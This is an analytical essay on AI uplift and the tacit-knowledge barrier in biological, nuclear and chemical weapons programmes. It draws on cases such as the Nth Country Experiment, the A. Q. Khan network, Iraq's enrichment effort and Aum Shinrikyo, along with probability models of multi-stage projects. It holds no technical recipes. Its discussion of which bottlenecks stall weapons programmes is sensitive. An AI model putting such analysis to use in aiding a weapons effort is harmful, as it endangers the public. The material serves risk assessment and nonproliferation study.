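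She has a good argument against dividing know-how into a list of capabilities. When two people work side by side for a long time, one may pass a skill to the other without either noticing. Experts listing the necessary capabilities would leave that skill out, and a model trained on what they wrote would probably lack it too.

Her warning against judging a whole project by one stage also applies here. Later stages need different expertise, and a failure in any of them can undo earlier work. In her view, even export controls work partly by making projects harder to put together, because a programme with poorly matched equipment must do extra research to make it work.

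Simple arithmetic shows how easy steps can add up to a hard project. Suppose that a person has a 90% chance of completing each step, that the steps are independent and that the person gets one try at each. The chance of completing n steps is then

P = 0.9ⁿ

If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, a project with three steps has about a 73% chance of succeeding, while one with ten equally easy steps has about a 35% chance.

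The odds are much better if the person can notice a failure and try again. Three tries at each step raise the chance of completing that step to 99.9%, and the chance of completing all ten to about 99%. Retrying is harder in real projects, because a mistake may not show until several steps later, and each new try takes time and material. Success therefore depends mostly on whether the person can tell which step went wrong. On SecureBio's scale, people learn to recognise common faults in weeks or months, but need years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

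Brent and McKelvey's argument is therefore strongest for short projects whose faults are well known and easy to see, and weaker for long projects in which mistakes stay hidden. The University of Virginia commentary, though sympathetic to them, also raises the question of whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy." A trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks gives some reason for caution, since those with a mid-2025 model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

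Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that assessors ask which stage a new tool makes easier, whether the benefit carries over to other stages, and what new expertise the tool requires. Brent and McKelvey's proposed benchmarks could help answer the first question. But if a benchmark scored each element of success separately, a model could score highly on all of them without being tested on the difficulty of making the parts work together.

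## The case that the barrier differs from one domain to another

Most of the argument so far has been about biology, and both sides tend to treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier that is either high or low. A third view is that chemical, biological, nuclear and explosives work differ in how much unwritten skill they need and in whether lacking that skill is the main obstacle.

Unwritten skill may rarely decide the outcome even in a field that requires a great deal of it, because almost nobody obtains the material. A modest skill requirement may be decisive where it is the only obstacle.

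### What specialists report

*Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026) concludes that AI's influence on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons varies by type of weapon and stage of development, and that a project must master every stage, "not just one". The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for the year-long study, which combined interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions.

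Some who argue that the barrier differs between domains think the fundamental challenge in nuclear work is still acquiring and processing the material, which no AI model can produce. In biology, they put more weight on hands-on experience and the unpredictability of living organisms. They also consider practical skill crucial in chemistry, alongside materials and safe handling.

Two of their other observations suggest that the barrier could come to differ more between domains. They expect commercial innovation to overlap much more with chemical and biological weapons work than with nuclear work, so products that replace skill, as PCR machines did, may spread unevenly across the domains. The written record also differs. The basic science of nuclear weapons is public, but important design details are classified. Those details are explicit knowledge, because they are written down, but a model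 trained on public text lacks them.

The survey is a weaker comparison than it may seem. Specialists answered questions about their own fields, so some of the differences between domains could come from differences between the groups of experts. Most of the core questions drew 20 to 42 answers in the nuclear field, 29 to 53 in the biological field and 17 to 34 in the chemical field. The answers were also opinions, given before any of the 2026 models existed, and no questions covered conventional explosives.

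The respondents saw tacit knowledge as a remaining barrier in all three domains, which partly supports the view that the barrier is strong everywhere. In Bajema and Zarka's account, the domains differ more in what else a project lacks than in whether tacit knowledge matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a trial and concludes that each domain needs its own evaluation.

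### Danzig's contrast between chemistry and biology

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, drew a sharper contrast between biological and chemical weapons in 2011. He had led *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, of the Japanese cult that tried to make both. At the launch he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". With chemical weapons, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report of the event.

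In Collins's terms, Danzig was saying that the biological work depended on somatic skill and the chemical work mainly on explicit knowledge. But this comparison assumes that the chemists were "appropriately trained". Trained chemists have already spent years in laboratories, so instructions that are enough for them may be of little use to a novice. The chemical work may have needed just as much tacit knowledge, which the chemists had acquired before they joined the project.

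One group is also limited evidence for comparing two sciences. The cult's lead biologist was a virologist, not a bacteriologist, so the contrast may partly reflect who happened to be on each team. The study also gave other reasons for the difference, not all of which concerned know-how.

Even if Danzig is right, the implications for AI are unclear. A language model is well suited to a field that relies on explicit knowledge, but it gives trained people little uplift if they can already find and follow the published instructions. Danzig's contrast is best treated as a hypothesis to test against the record of other chemical programmes.

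### A simple model of binding constraints

Some arithmetic shows why the binding constraint matters so much. Suppose that a project needs know-how, materials and organisation, and fails if any of them is missing. Its chance of success is

P = K × M × O

K is the chance that the group has enough know-how, M is the chance that it has the materials given that know-how, and O is the chance that its organisation holds together given both. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a longer product of the same form in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare AI developers' risk thresholds. They point out that the multiplication is exact only if each probability is conditional on the earlier requirements being met.

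Now suppose that AI help raises know-how from 0.2 to 0.6. The numbers here are invented and describe no real weapon.

| Other conditions together (M × O) | Success before | Success after | Ratio | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 3 | 0.0004 |

The chance of success triples in both cases, which adds one success in every five attempts in the first and one in every 2,500 in the second. Even perfect know-how could not raise the second project's chance above 0.001, because something else limits it. A trial that measured only know-how would find an uplift of 3 in either case, so its result would not show which row of the table applied.

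Anterola and colleagues likewise conclude that, for biological risk, a very large gain in information may hardly change the overall chance of success while physical bottlenecks remain severe. Economists have a similar theory about ordinary work, Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies this theory to AI and warns that the share of a job's steps that AI can do may be a misleading guide to its effect on the job, because the steps depend on one another. Counting how many of Brent and McKelvey's "elements of success" a model can describe could mislead in the same way.

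A small absolute gain in the chance of success can still be a serious risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm done by each success. In the table, the first gain is 500 times the second. If the number of attempts were the same and each success in the second case did 500 times as much harm, AI help would add the same amount of expected harm in both cases.

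*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) suggests that AI may also lead more people to attempt laboratory work by making it look more achievable, which raises the risk that one of them succeeds. The risk could rise even if AI did not improve each person's chances.

### Where the model fails

People who understand the work can also plan it better, divide it more sensibly and waste less, but the table holds everything else constant when know-how rises. Suppose the same rise in know-how also doubles the value for the other conditions in the second row, from 0.001 to 0.002. The chance of success then rises sixfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0012, instead of threefold. That chance is still small, but the table's simple model leaves out more than half of the increase.

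*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes similar problems in models of cyberattacks. AI may help someone plan an attack or choose what to do next, and this help doesn't belong to any single step. The models also count each step as either a success or a failure, so they miss cases where partial success at one step makes a later one harder.

Good conditions also tend to occur together. In another invented example, half of all groups are competent and have a 0.9 chance of meeting each of two conditions, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average for each condition is 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 25% of groups meeting both. The true figure is 41%, because the competent groups usually meet both conditions and the others usually meet neither.

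Anterola and colleagues deal with this in biology by estimating probabilities separately for each level of skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) goes further, describing would-be attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. No single attribute determines how dangerous a group is, because a small group with little money or equipment might still know its subject well and be able to work for months. Zhang uses the same attributes for every domain, so a difference between domains would show up in which attribute holds a particular group back.

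Multiplying probabilities also makes a project look harder than it is if the analyst leaves out alternatives. If a group has two independent ways to meet a condition, and each has a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. An analyst who knew of only one would estimate the chance at 0.3.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls carelessly multiplying the probabilities of successive stages the "multiple-stage fallacy". He cites a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By that method, Trump had a 25% chance once he had passed four stages, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky argues that when people imagine the earlier stages going well, they don't revise their estimates for the later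 ones enough. He adds that people prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages almost automatically produces a lower answer.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had also criticised, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out alternatives because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. His defence is reasonable, since the errors Yudkowsky lists are avoidable and don't make multiplication itself wrong. But the method needs good numbers, which nobody has for many of these threats. Anterola and colleagues note that cyber estimates can be checked against records of real attacks, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the estimates for each stage rest on expert judgement.

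The numbers also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from physical and tacit bottlenecks "time-limited" because laboratory automation and biological design tools are already eroding them. The product is therefore more useful for choosing which condition to examine than for calculating the probability of an attack.

### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about the main obstacle in each domain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it is acquiring expertise and fitting the stages of a project together. Brent and McKelvey think assessors have put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. The third view is that skill will be the main obstacle in some fields and material in others. The most informative historical cases are projects that had plenty of one thing and still stalled. If a programme failed despite ample money and material, that is evidence that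 know-how was the main obstacle. A skilled team's failure to obtain the material is evidence against this. The main obstacle may also differ within a domain, because a novice and a state laboratory lack different things.

The sources also disagree about which kinds of tacit knowledge AI can supply. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) expects AI assistants to do little to supply somatic skill, but suggests they could lower the barriers posed by relational and collective knowledge. Collins expects collective knowledge to stay tacit. Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "collective knowledge". The 2023 paper describes it as something that emerges when people combine many areas of expertise, and a model trained on all of those areas could help supply it. Collins and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mean knowledge that people gain only by belonging to a community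 or team, which a model would not acquire by training on many texts.

AI is likely to lower the tacit knowledge barrier only partly. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2013 that information technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Bajema and Zarka add that automation can create a need for new tacit skills, though they expect AI to do more of the hands-on work as it is combined with robotics. If each domain needs a different mixture of somatic, relational and collective knowledge, the same model could remove much of the barrier in one domain and little in another.

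It is disputed whether existing tests measure the tacit knowledge barrier at all. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uplift in biology is hard to quantify partly because of the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues found that most biological tests concentrate on the stages where information is the main barrier. Zhang adds that developers often assume different attackers, so two developers may appear to be measuring the same risk when they are not.

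Hands-on trials can detect physical skill that written tests miss. But organisers normally give every participant a working laboratory and the necessary supplies, which they must do to isolate the effect of know-how, so these trials cannot show whether know-how would be the limiting factor outside the trial.

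## Nuclear weapons: know-how, material and organisation

Nuclear programmes can help identify the binding constraint, because several states had the documents, the money or the equipment and still stalled. A shortage of know-how explains some of their delays but fewer of the outright failures, which often had more to do with how governments ran the work.

### Laboratories that had the documents

In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore. Its designers were able and could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but Dennis recounts that their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

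Livermore had money, material and documents, so its failures suggest that its new designers lacked know-how. But they also wanted to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos, using novel materials and techniques. A team copying a proven design might have done better. The failures are therefore good evidence that documents did not prepare a new team to innovate, but weaker evidence that a team would need more than documents to copy an existing design.

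The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviets had documents from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and the British had scientists returning from the American project, including Fuchs himself. A 1946 American law cut Britain off from further help, but if tacit knowledge simply travelled with people, the British should still have had a much easier time than the Soviets. Yet in Dennis's account, both countries had to work out the know-how afresh, and the British ended up with a slightly different device. One likely reason is that the people who machined the parts and assembled the American weapons had skills of their own, which a few returning physicists could not bring home.

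Dennis also reports that the American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Designers spend those years learning to judge how small changes will affect a weapon, a skill that a state building its first one needs less. A first bomb can take less time to build. The Manhattan Project took less than four years, although nobody who joined it had ever made a nuclear weapon. Its staff relied on skills from neighbouring fields. Many American physicists of the 1930s, for example, had built radios as a hobby, which taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and trace faults.

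Later programmes lost time too. According to news reports that Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan a weapon blueprint and some of the necessary material in 1982, but this did little to speed up Pakistan's work. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about their enrichment equipment, which concentrates the type of uranium that reactors and weapons use, but kept losing machines to a small assembly mistake. At first they could not tell what was wrong, and finding the cause by trial and error probably delayed them by some weeks.

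All this fits Dennis's description of missing know-how as a "show slower". He values the delay because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. But a state with money, time, a civil nuclear industry and a firm decision to build weapons is hard to stop, and he gives North Korea as the example.

States have mostly acquired nuclear weapons know-how by training their own people. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad instead, often to civil laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads trained at one American national laboratory, and at least one of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan also found no exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to countries with nuclear ambitions after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Western governments had feared one. Dennis mentions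 a possible exception, an Iranian effort to learn a specialised skill from a former Soviet weapons scientist. Either way, the knowledge moved from person to person, as theories of tacit knowledge predict, and a patient government could arrange such transfers.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Analysts called this the "Nth country problem". Livermore set out to test one part of it, whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and had no access to secrets could produce a credible design.

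According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, the experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Livermore had planned for one year, but the work lasted until the spring of 1967. The laboratory then judged it a success, concluding that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The State Department called the design "workable" in an internal notice.

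The organisers tried to keep unwritten knowledge out by allowing the physicists to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert gave something away through a facial expression. But the physicists still received expert help. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), a magazine account, they could describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. A real Nth country would have had to run such tests itself and rely on its own measurements.

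James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the official report, placed the team in the top quarter of American physicists with PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He also told officials that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer than a stolen set of blueprints. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do. For people this able, the public literature of the 1960s was apparently enough for a paper design, so a better source of explicit knowledge could add less at that stage.

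Even the experiment's success is uncertain. The historian Alex Wellerstein pointed out that censors had removed the passages that would show whether the design would have worked. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) reads the surviving fragments of Livermore's critique to mean that the physicists were more confident than they had reason to be. Their best evidence was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Records released since then somewhat strengthen the case that the design would have worked, because they show that Frank also told officials in the late 1960s that the experiment had succeeded. But this was the sponsor's judgement of its own project, and the technical reasons for it remain secret.

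Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), not scientific know-how. The National Security Archive also calls such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. They may well be right, but the experiment could not have shown it, because nobody on the team had to produce the material, build the device or test it. Those stages also need know-how, much of it practical, and Wellerstein thinks that designing a bomb on paper is trivial by comparison. The experiment tested whether secrecy about design would stop a talented team, and it seems that it did not.

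### How outside help slowed its recipients

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, disputes the idea that a supplier who sells equipment along with documents will transfer know-how better than documents alone would. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | What can limit the effect |
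|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, regulation, monitoring, cyber security, sabotage |
| Adoption | Users put it into production or widespread use | Tacit knowledge, technical complexity, a poor fit with local industry, weak capacity to absorb new methods |
| Integration | Users alter their existing systems to include it | Complex systems, poor governance, weak motivation, inability to manufacture at home |
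| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | International norms, confidence-building measures, arms control |

The need for tacit knowledge is one of more than a dozen obstacles, and it falls mainly under adoption. A technology that supplied all of this knowledge would leave the other obstacles in place, though it might affect them, because obstacles can interact. For example, a complicated technology does more damage in an organisation that is already short of engineers.

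By one count that Montgomery cites, states passed sensitive nuclear technology to others at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. He examines the case of A. Q. Khan, in which outside help should have worked best. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, stole enrichment plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, and later ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many accounts say he accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons.

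Montgomery thinks Khan mostly slowed Pakistan's programme. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain the designers' choices, and were for a design Urenco had already abandoned. To follow them, Pakistan dropped an effort of its own and had to change all its other enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, while programmes that developed their own took an average of two. Libya and Iran then inherited the same difficulties, along with worn and broken parts. Khan said the two countries lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how.

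The network also made its customers easier to catch. They all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a shipment they had followed from the factory. The network's collapse exposed its customers' plans as well as Pakistan's.

The argument is strongest for Pakistan, whose own project can be compared with the imported one. Even there the comparison is rough, because the programmes in the two-year average were not all trying to build the same machine. It is harder to argue that Khan slowed Libya, which had few alternatives. Montgomery acknowledges that North Korea chose better equipment and soon learned to make it at home. He adds that its first nuclear test, in 2006, did not depend on Khan's technology, though the technology has probably made its stockpile larger.

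### Technology within reach of most states

The six-year estimate comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, who has much less confidence in technical barriers. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) drew on the history of enrichment technology in twenty countries to argue that nearly all states could now develop a basic version, even without foreign help, and that institutions built to control technology would therefore no longer be adequate.

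He explained the change in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview. In the 1950s, when the United States designed its policy, enrichment required the most advanced engineering tools of the day. Ordinary industry later surpassed those requirements as manufacturing improved for commercial reasons, and the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s without anyone having to simplify weapons work.

More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently, and most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons. Some feel threatened and others want the status. He proposes reducing the threats and strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons, so that a leader who sought them would be vilified at home and abroad.

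His evidence concerns enrichment, which is only one stage of a programme. He also told MIT News that states still face the difficulty of knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this. Know-how is therefore still an obstacle in his account, but it is knowledge of how to organise a programme rather than of engineering.

Kemp and Montgomery both think that a well-run domestic effort can do better than an imported one, but they disagree about controls. Montgomery argues that export controls and surveillance helped turn the Khan network into a success for its opponents. Kemp thinks that existing policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied, and that secret programmes are very hard to detect. The two may be describing different kinds of state. Controls are most effective against countries that must buy what they cannot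 make, and those countries are already the least able to use what they buy.

### Hymans on management

Nuclear weapons projects have succeeded less often since 1970, even though the technology has become easier to obtain. Seven countries started dedicated projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) counts another ten that had started since then. Three succeeded, after about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's outcome was still open. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, the first seven would all have succeeded only about once in 160 times, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

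Hymans considers the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty the most credible of the usual explanations for the slowdown, but he says it became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Poverty does not explain the slowdown either, because China succeeded during a famine-stricken period while Iraq and Libya spent vast sums and failed. He blames management, because nuclear projects need many specialists who are committed, creative and willing to cooperate, and this requires leaders to respect their professional judgement. Most later projects belonged to governments that relied on greed and fear instead.

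Iraq is his most detailed example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the programme, set rival teams to duplicate each other's work and demanded sudden technical changes. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the enrichment team, how long a first working machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first test run. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

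Better technical advice would not have helped Obeidi much, because he already had a realistic estimate but could not safely give it to the man in charge. When inspectors reached Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, they found large, well-equipped secret facilities. Hymans thinks a motivated professional team could have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years.

The theory has weaknesses. Hymans admits that the quality of institutions is difficult to measure precisely, which creates a risk of calling a programme badly managed because it failed. Stalin's Soviet Union is a hard case for the theory, and Hymans has to explain its success by saying that physicists kept their autonomy inside the police state. Hibbs (2013), reviewing Hymans's book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, accepts that the case studies show the importance of good management, but notes that the book aims at something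 far more ambitious, a general "theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency".

The book's other cases have mixed causes. Yugoslavia organised its programme poorly, but it also lost scientists to the West. In Argentina, Juan Perón alienated the country's own scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who claimed to have nuclear secrets. Perón lacked the expertise to recognise the fraud, so this was a failure of know-how as much as of management. By contrast, Hibbs describes Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's programme, as an organisational "genius" with the freedom to do his job.

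Kemp's findings suggest another reason for the low success rate after 1970. Many well-organised states could have built weapons but chose not to, so the states still trying were more likely to be badly run. Management may therefore have determined which states succeeded, but only among those with a motive to try.

These causes are hard to separate in Libya's case. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used what Khan promised, Hymans blames mismanagement, and Montgomery suspects that the government partly wanted a bargaining chip. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. A shortage of skill alone should have left more signs of failed attempts. The unopened crates suggest that Libya lacked the will or the organisation even to begin.

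### States and non-state groups

Governments run all these programmes. A government that has know-how and organisation but lacks fissile material can eventually produce it by training people and building an industry. A small group cannot build an industry, so it would need material that a state has already produced and guards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for malicious actors is access to high-quality nuclear material, not access to hazardous knowledge. The Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, reached this view after workshops with nuclear security experts. It adds that inherent physical barriers distinguish nuclear risks from those in biology and cyber security. AI companies have an interest in the conclusion that knowledge is not the main problem, but historians at the National Security Archive, who have no such interest,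 also put material first.

The histories of state programmes are a poor guide to what else would hold back a non-state group. The Nth Country Experiment is also a poor guide, because its physicists were designing for a government that wanted a militarily significant weapon. Wellerstein considers the experiment probably useless as evidence about terrorism.

Know-how could still matter to a group that somehow obtained fissile material. But as long as the chance of obtaining it is very small, better advice adds little to the overall chance that a group builds a weapon. The same advice could save a determined state months or years, so for nuclear weapons, AI is most likely to benefit those who already have the most resources.

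### What AI advice could and could not change

Bajema and Zarka reach a similar conclusion in their nuclear chapter, "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They expect AI to help mainly with work that already exists as data or that machines already do. They also warn against treating capability as intent, because a state that becomes more able to build a weapon will not necessarily decide to build one. Some countries have mastered enrichment and stopped there, which supports this point.

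Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to have a small net effect, partly because governments tightened controls after each serious lapse came to light, such as Iraq's hidden programme or the Khan network, and this tended to restore the system's balance. AI could speed up some of a weapons programme's engineering, but it could also help analysts find suspicious sites by picking out anomalies in satellite data for a person to check.

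His evidence on detection is mixed and somewhat old. In a pilot study published in 2021, a machine-learning system searched news articles for signs of weapons work and missed known cases. Today's models are far more capable, so that failure is weak evidence of what they would miss. Two of his other concerns remain more relevant. Inspectors may hesitate to act on a result nobody can explain, and a state could use AI to fabricate evidence that hides its activities.

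Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply to Montgomery that his historical cases concern equipment, which arrives without the understanding needed to use it, whereas AI may pass on some of that understanding. They add that general-purpose AI is already widespread in business, so states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations.

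The first objection is stronger because it concerns the stage at which Montgomery expects tacit knowledge to be an obstacle. The analogy with Ukraine's drone hobbyists is weaker because they had already practised the skill the army needed, while using AI at work is very different from running a nuclear programme.

Allison and Herzog do not think that AI removes the need for material. They write that limits on material and output would remain even with superintelligent design aids. Their main concern is a race between technologies that help a state to build weapons secretly and technologies that help others to notice. They measure it with a simple index:

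RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In the model, a secret programme's ability to avoid detection starts at 20, and the rest of the world's ability to detect it starts at 50. The ability to avoid detection then grows smoothly with commercial technology, while the ability to detect rises in occasional steps. In the basic scenarios, the expected number of undetected weapons programmes over ten years is 0.17 with slow AI progress and 0.40 with very fast progress. A large early investment in detection reduces the slow-progress figure almost to zero, but the fast-progress figure only to 0.39.

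The two authors stress that these scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The results depend heavily on numbers they had to choose. For example, they represent the limits on material as a ceiling on P, but set it at 120, more than twice the present level of detection. A lower ceiling would have made the fast scenario look less alarming. The index also combines know-how with every other technology that helps a secret programme, so it cannot show how much of the danger comes from the erosion of tacit knowledge.

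The race depends on institutions as well as software. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has usually improved after a crisis, and that commercial secrecy, concerns about sovereignty or slow validation may leave promising tools unused for years. Inspectors who want to use AI therefore face their own version of Montgomery's adoption and integration stages.

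## Chemical weapons: trained chemists, scale and organisation

Chemists are much more common than experienced nuclear weapons designers. Universities worldwide teach chemistry, and companies employ chemists to make medicines, plastics and paint. Much of the skill a chemical weapons programme needs therefore exists outside such programmes, which is the main reason to expect tacit knowledge to matter differently for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones.

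### Skills that exist outside weapons programmes

Declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, give a rough measure of how widespread chemical work is. About 90 states regularly declare their facilities and activities, and some declarations run to more than 2,000 pages, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group set up under its scientific advisory board.

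No treaty could make such common skills rare, so prevention depends partly on chemists' professional norms. The OPCW's education advisers helped write ethical guidelines for chemists. In *Past as Prologue?*, a study of why non-state groups adopt or reject chemical and biological weapons, Revill (2017) argued that more scientists should learn how others could misuse their work. Earlier research had found little awareness of the problem among European academics.

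A chemistry degree teaches somatic skills, such as handling equipment and noticing when something looks wrong, but many chemists never scale up a process. The OPCW's advisers say that illicit work has historically required a great deal of tacit knowledge gained through troubleshooting, optimisation and scaling up. They also name materials, equipment and supply chains as barriers, but do not say which barrier has mattered most.

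Scale matters partly because of hidden variables. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for conditions that affect an experiment but that chemists mostly don't account for, because they don't know the conditions matter or can't easily control them. One example is seasonal change in a laboratory's surroundings, which chemists mention to one another privately, if at all. A physicist can describe a single hydrogen atom almost completely, but the number of hidden variables grows as chemists move towards real industrial systems. Some knowledge of these variables is relational, but some does not exist until somebody works at the new scale, as at Stepnogorsk.

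Revill quotes a similar observation by Julian Perry Robinson, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, who wrote that "increasingly severe technological constraint sets in" as designers aim for mass destruction. How much know-how a chemical weapon requires therefore depends on the effect a group wants. Revill concludes that sophisticated weapons with enormous effects are possible but unlikely in the hands of non-state groups in Europe, and that public health agencies should also prepare for much smaller incidents.

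He also noted that the chemical weapons in use today are largely those of 100 years ago. Chemists have published a vast amount since then, so a general shortage of chemical information probably did not hold weapon makers back. But the lack of change is not clear evidence of a technical barrier, because the treaty and a strong taboo also discouraged governments from developing new weapons.

### Aum Shinrikyo

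The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-studied case of a non-state group with a chemical weapons programme. It released a nerve agent in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. The group had money, trained scientists and several years to work. According to a count Revill cites, it attempted at least ten chemical and ten biological attacks before the one in Tokyo.

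Danzig's team at the Center for a New American Security interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo over three years and corresponded with former leaders. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the team's ten summary observations. The group's biological programme failed. Its chemical programme fell well short of the mass killing its leaders wanted but was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, so the death toll is a poor measure of what the group had learned to do.

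Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also counts the group as a failure, but was writing about its biological work, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The cult is a useful comparison because its chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, source of money and need for secrecy, so these cannot easily explain why the chemical one got further. Danzig pointed to the chemists' training, which allowed them to work from written instructions, though his team called the reasons complex. The problems that the two programmes shared are more likely to explain why both disappointed the cult's leaders.

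Secrecy was one of these problems. The cult's leaders did most of the important work themselves, even driving the trucks. This made the programmes easier to hide but severely limited the range of skills they could draw on. Japan had many chemists and engineers, but the cult could use only those it trusted. Danzig's team expects other groups to face the same choice between secrecy and skills. The number of trained people in a country is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a secret group can use.

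The cult's hierarchy made its programmes easy to start and fund, but it also gave power and resources to people who were badly placed to judge the work. According to CNAS, leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. Obeidi also gave a false estimate in Iraq's nuclear programme, but he did so out of fear, whereas Asahara's lieutenants seem to have wanted favour. In both cases the person in charge made decisions based on bad information.

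Revill cites a theory that centralised organisations coordinate attacks well but innovate less than loosely organised ones, which carry out their ideas badly. Aum Shinrikyo is a partial exception. It was highly centralised but still tried new weapons, perhaps because its leaders were fascinated by technology. Danzig's team suggests that this enthusiasm also hampered the cult, since nobody below the leaders could easily tell them that a favourite project was going badly. The cult persuaded, isolated or killed members who dissented.

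Fear of the police also slowed the work. Danzig's team calls the Japanese police "remarkably lax", yet even occasional or expected police action made the cult shelve its programmes several times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues the same about inspections. However, the journalist David Ignatius, whom Wittes quotes, reported that the police had evidence of chemical weapons production but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned it. The treaty that the OPCW oversees took effect in 1997 and obliges its members to pass such laws, so a similar group would probably have less time today.

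The cult persisted despite repeated accidents and failures. Danzig's team warns that governments should treat a terrorist group's failure with such weapons less as a comfort than as a sign that the group may eventually succeed. This supports Dennis's idea that missing know-how slows a project without stopping it.

The evidence comes from one unusual group, and much of it was recalled by convicted members more than a decade later. Danzig's team says the history has gaps and uncertainties. Even so, the findings help show what better technical advice could have changed. It might have made up for part of the shortage of skills, but it would not have made Asahara's lieutenants honest with him, put people with better judgement in charge or removed the fear of the police.

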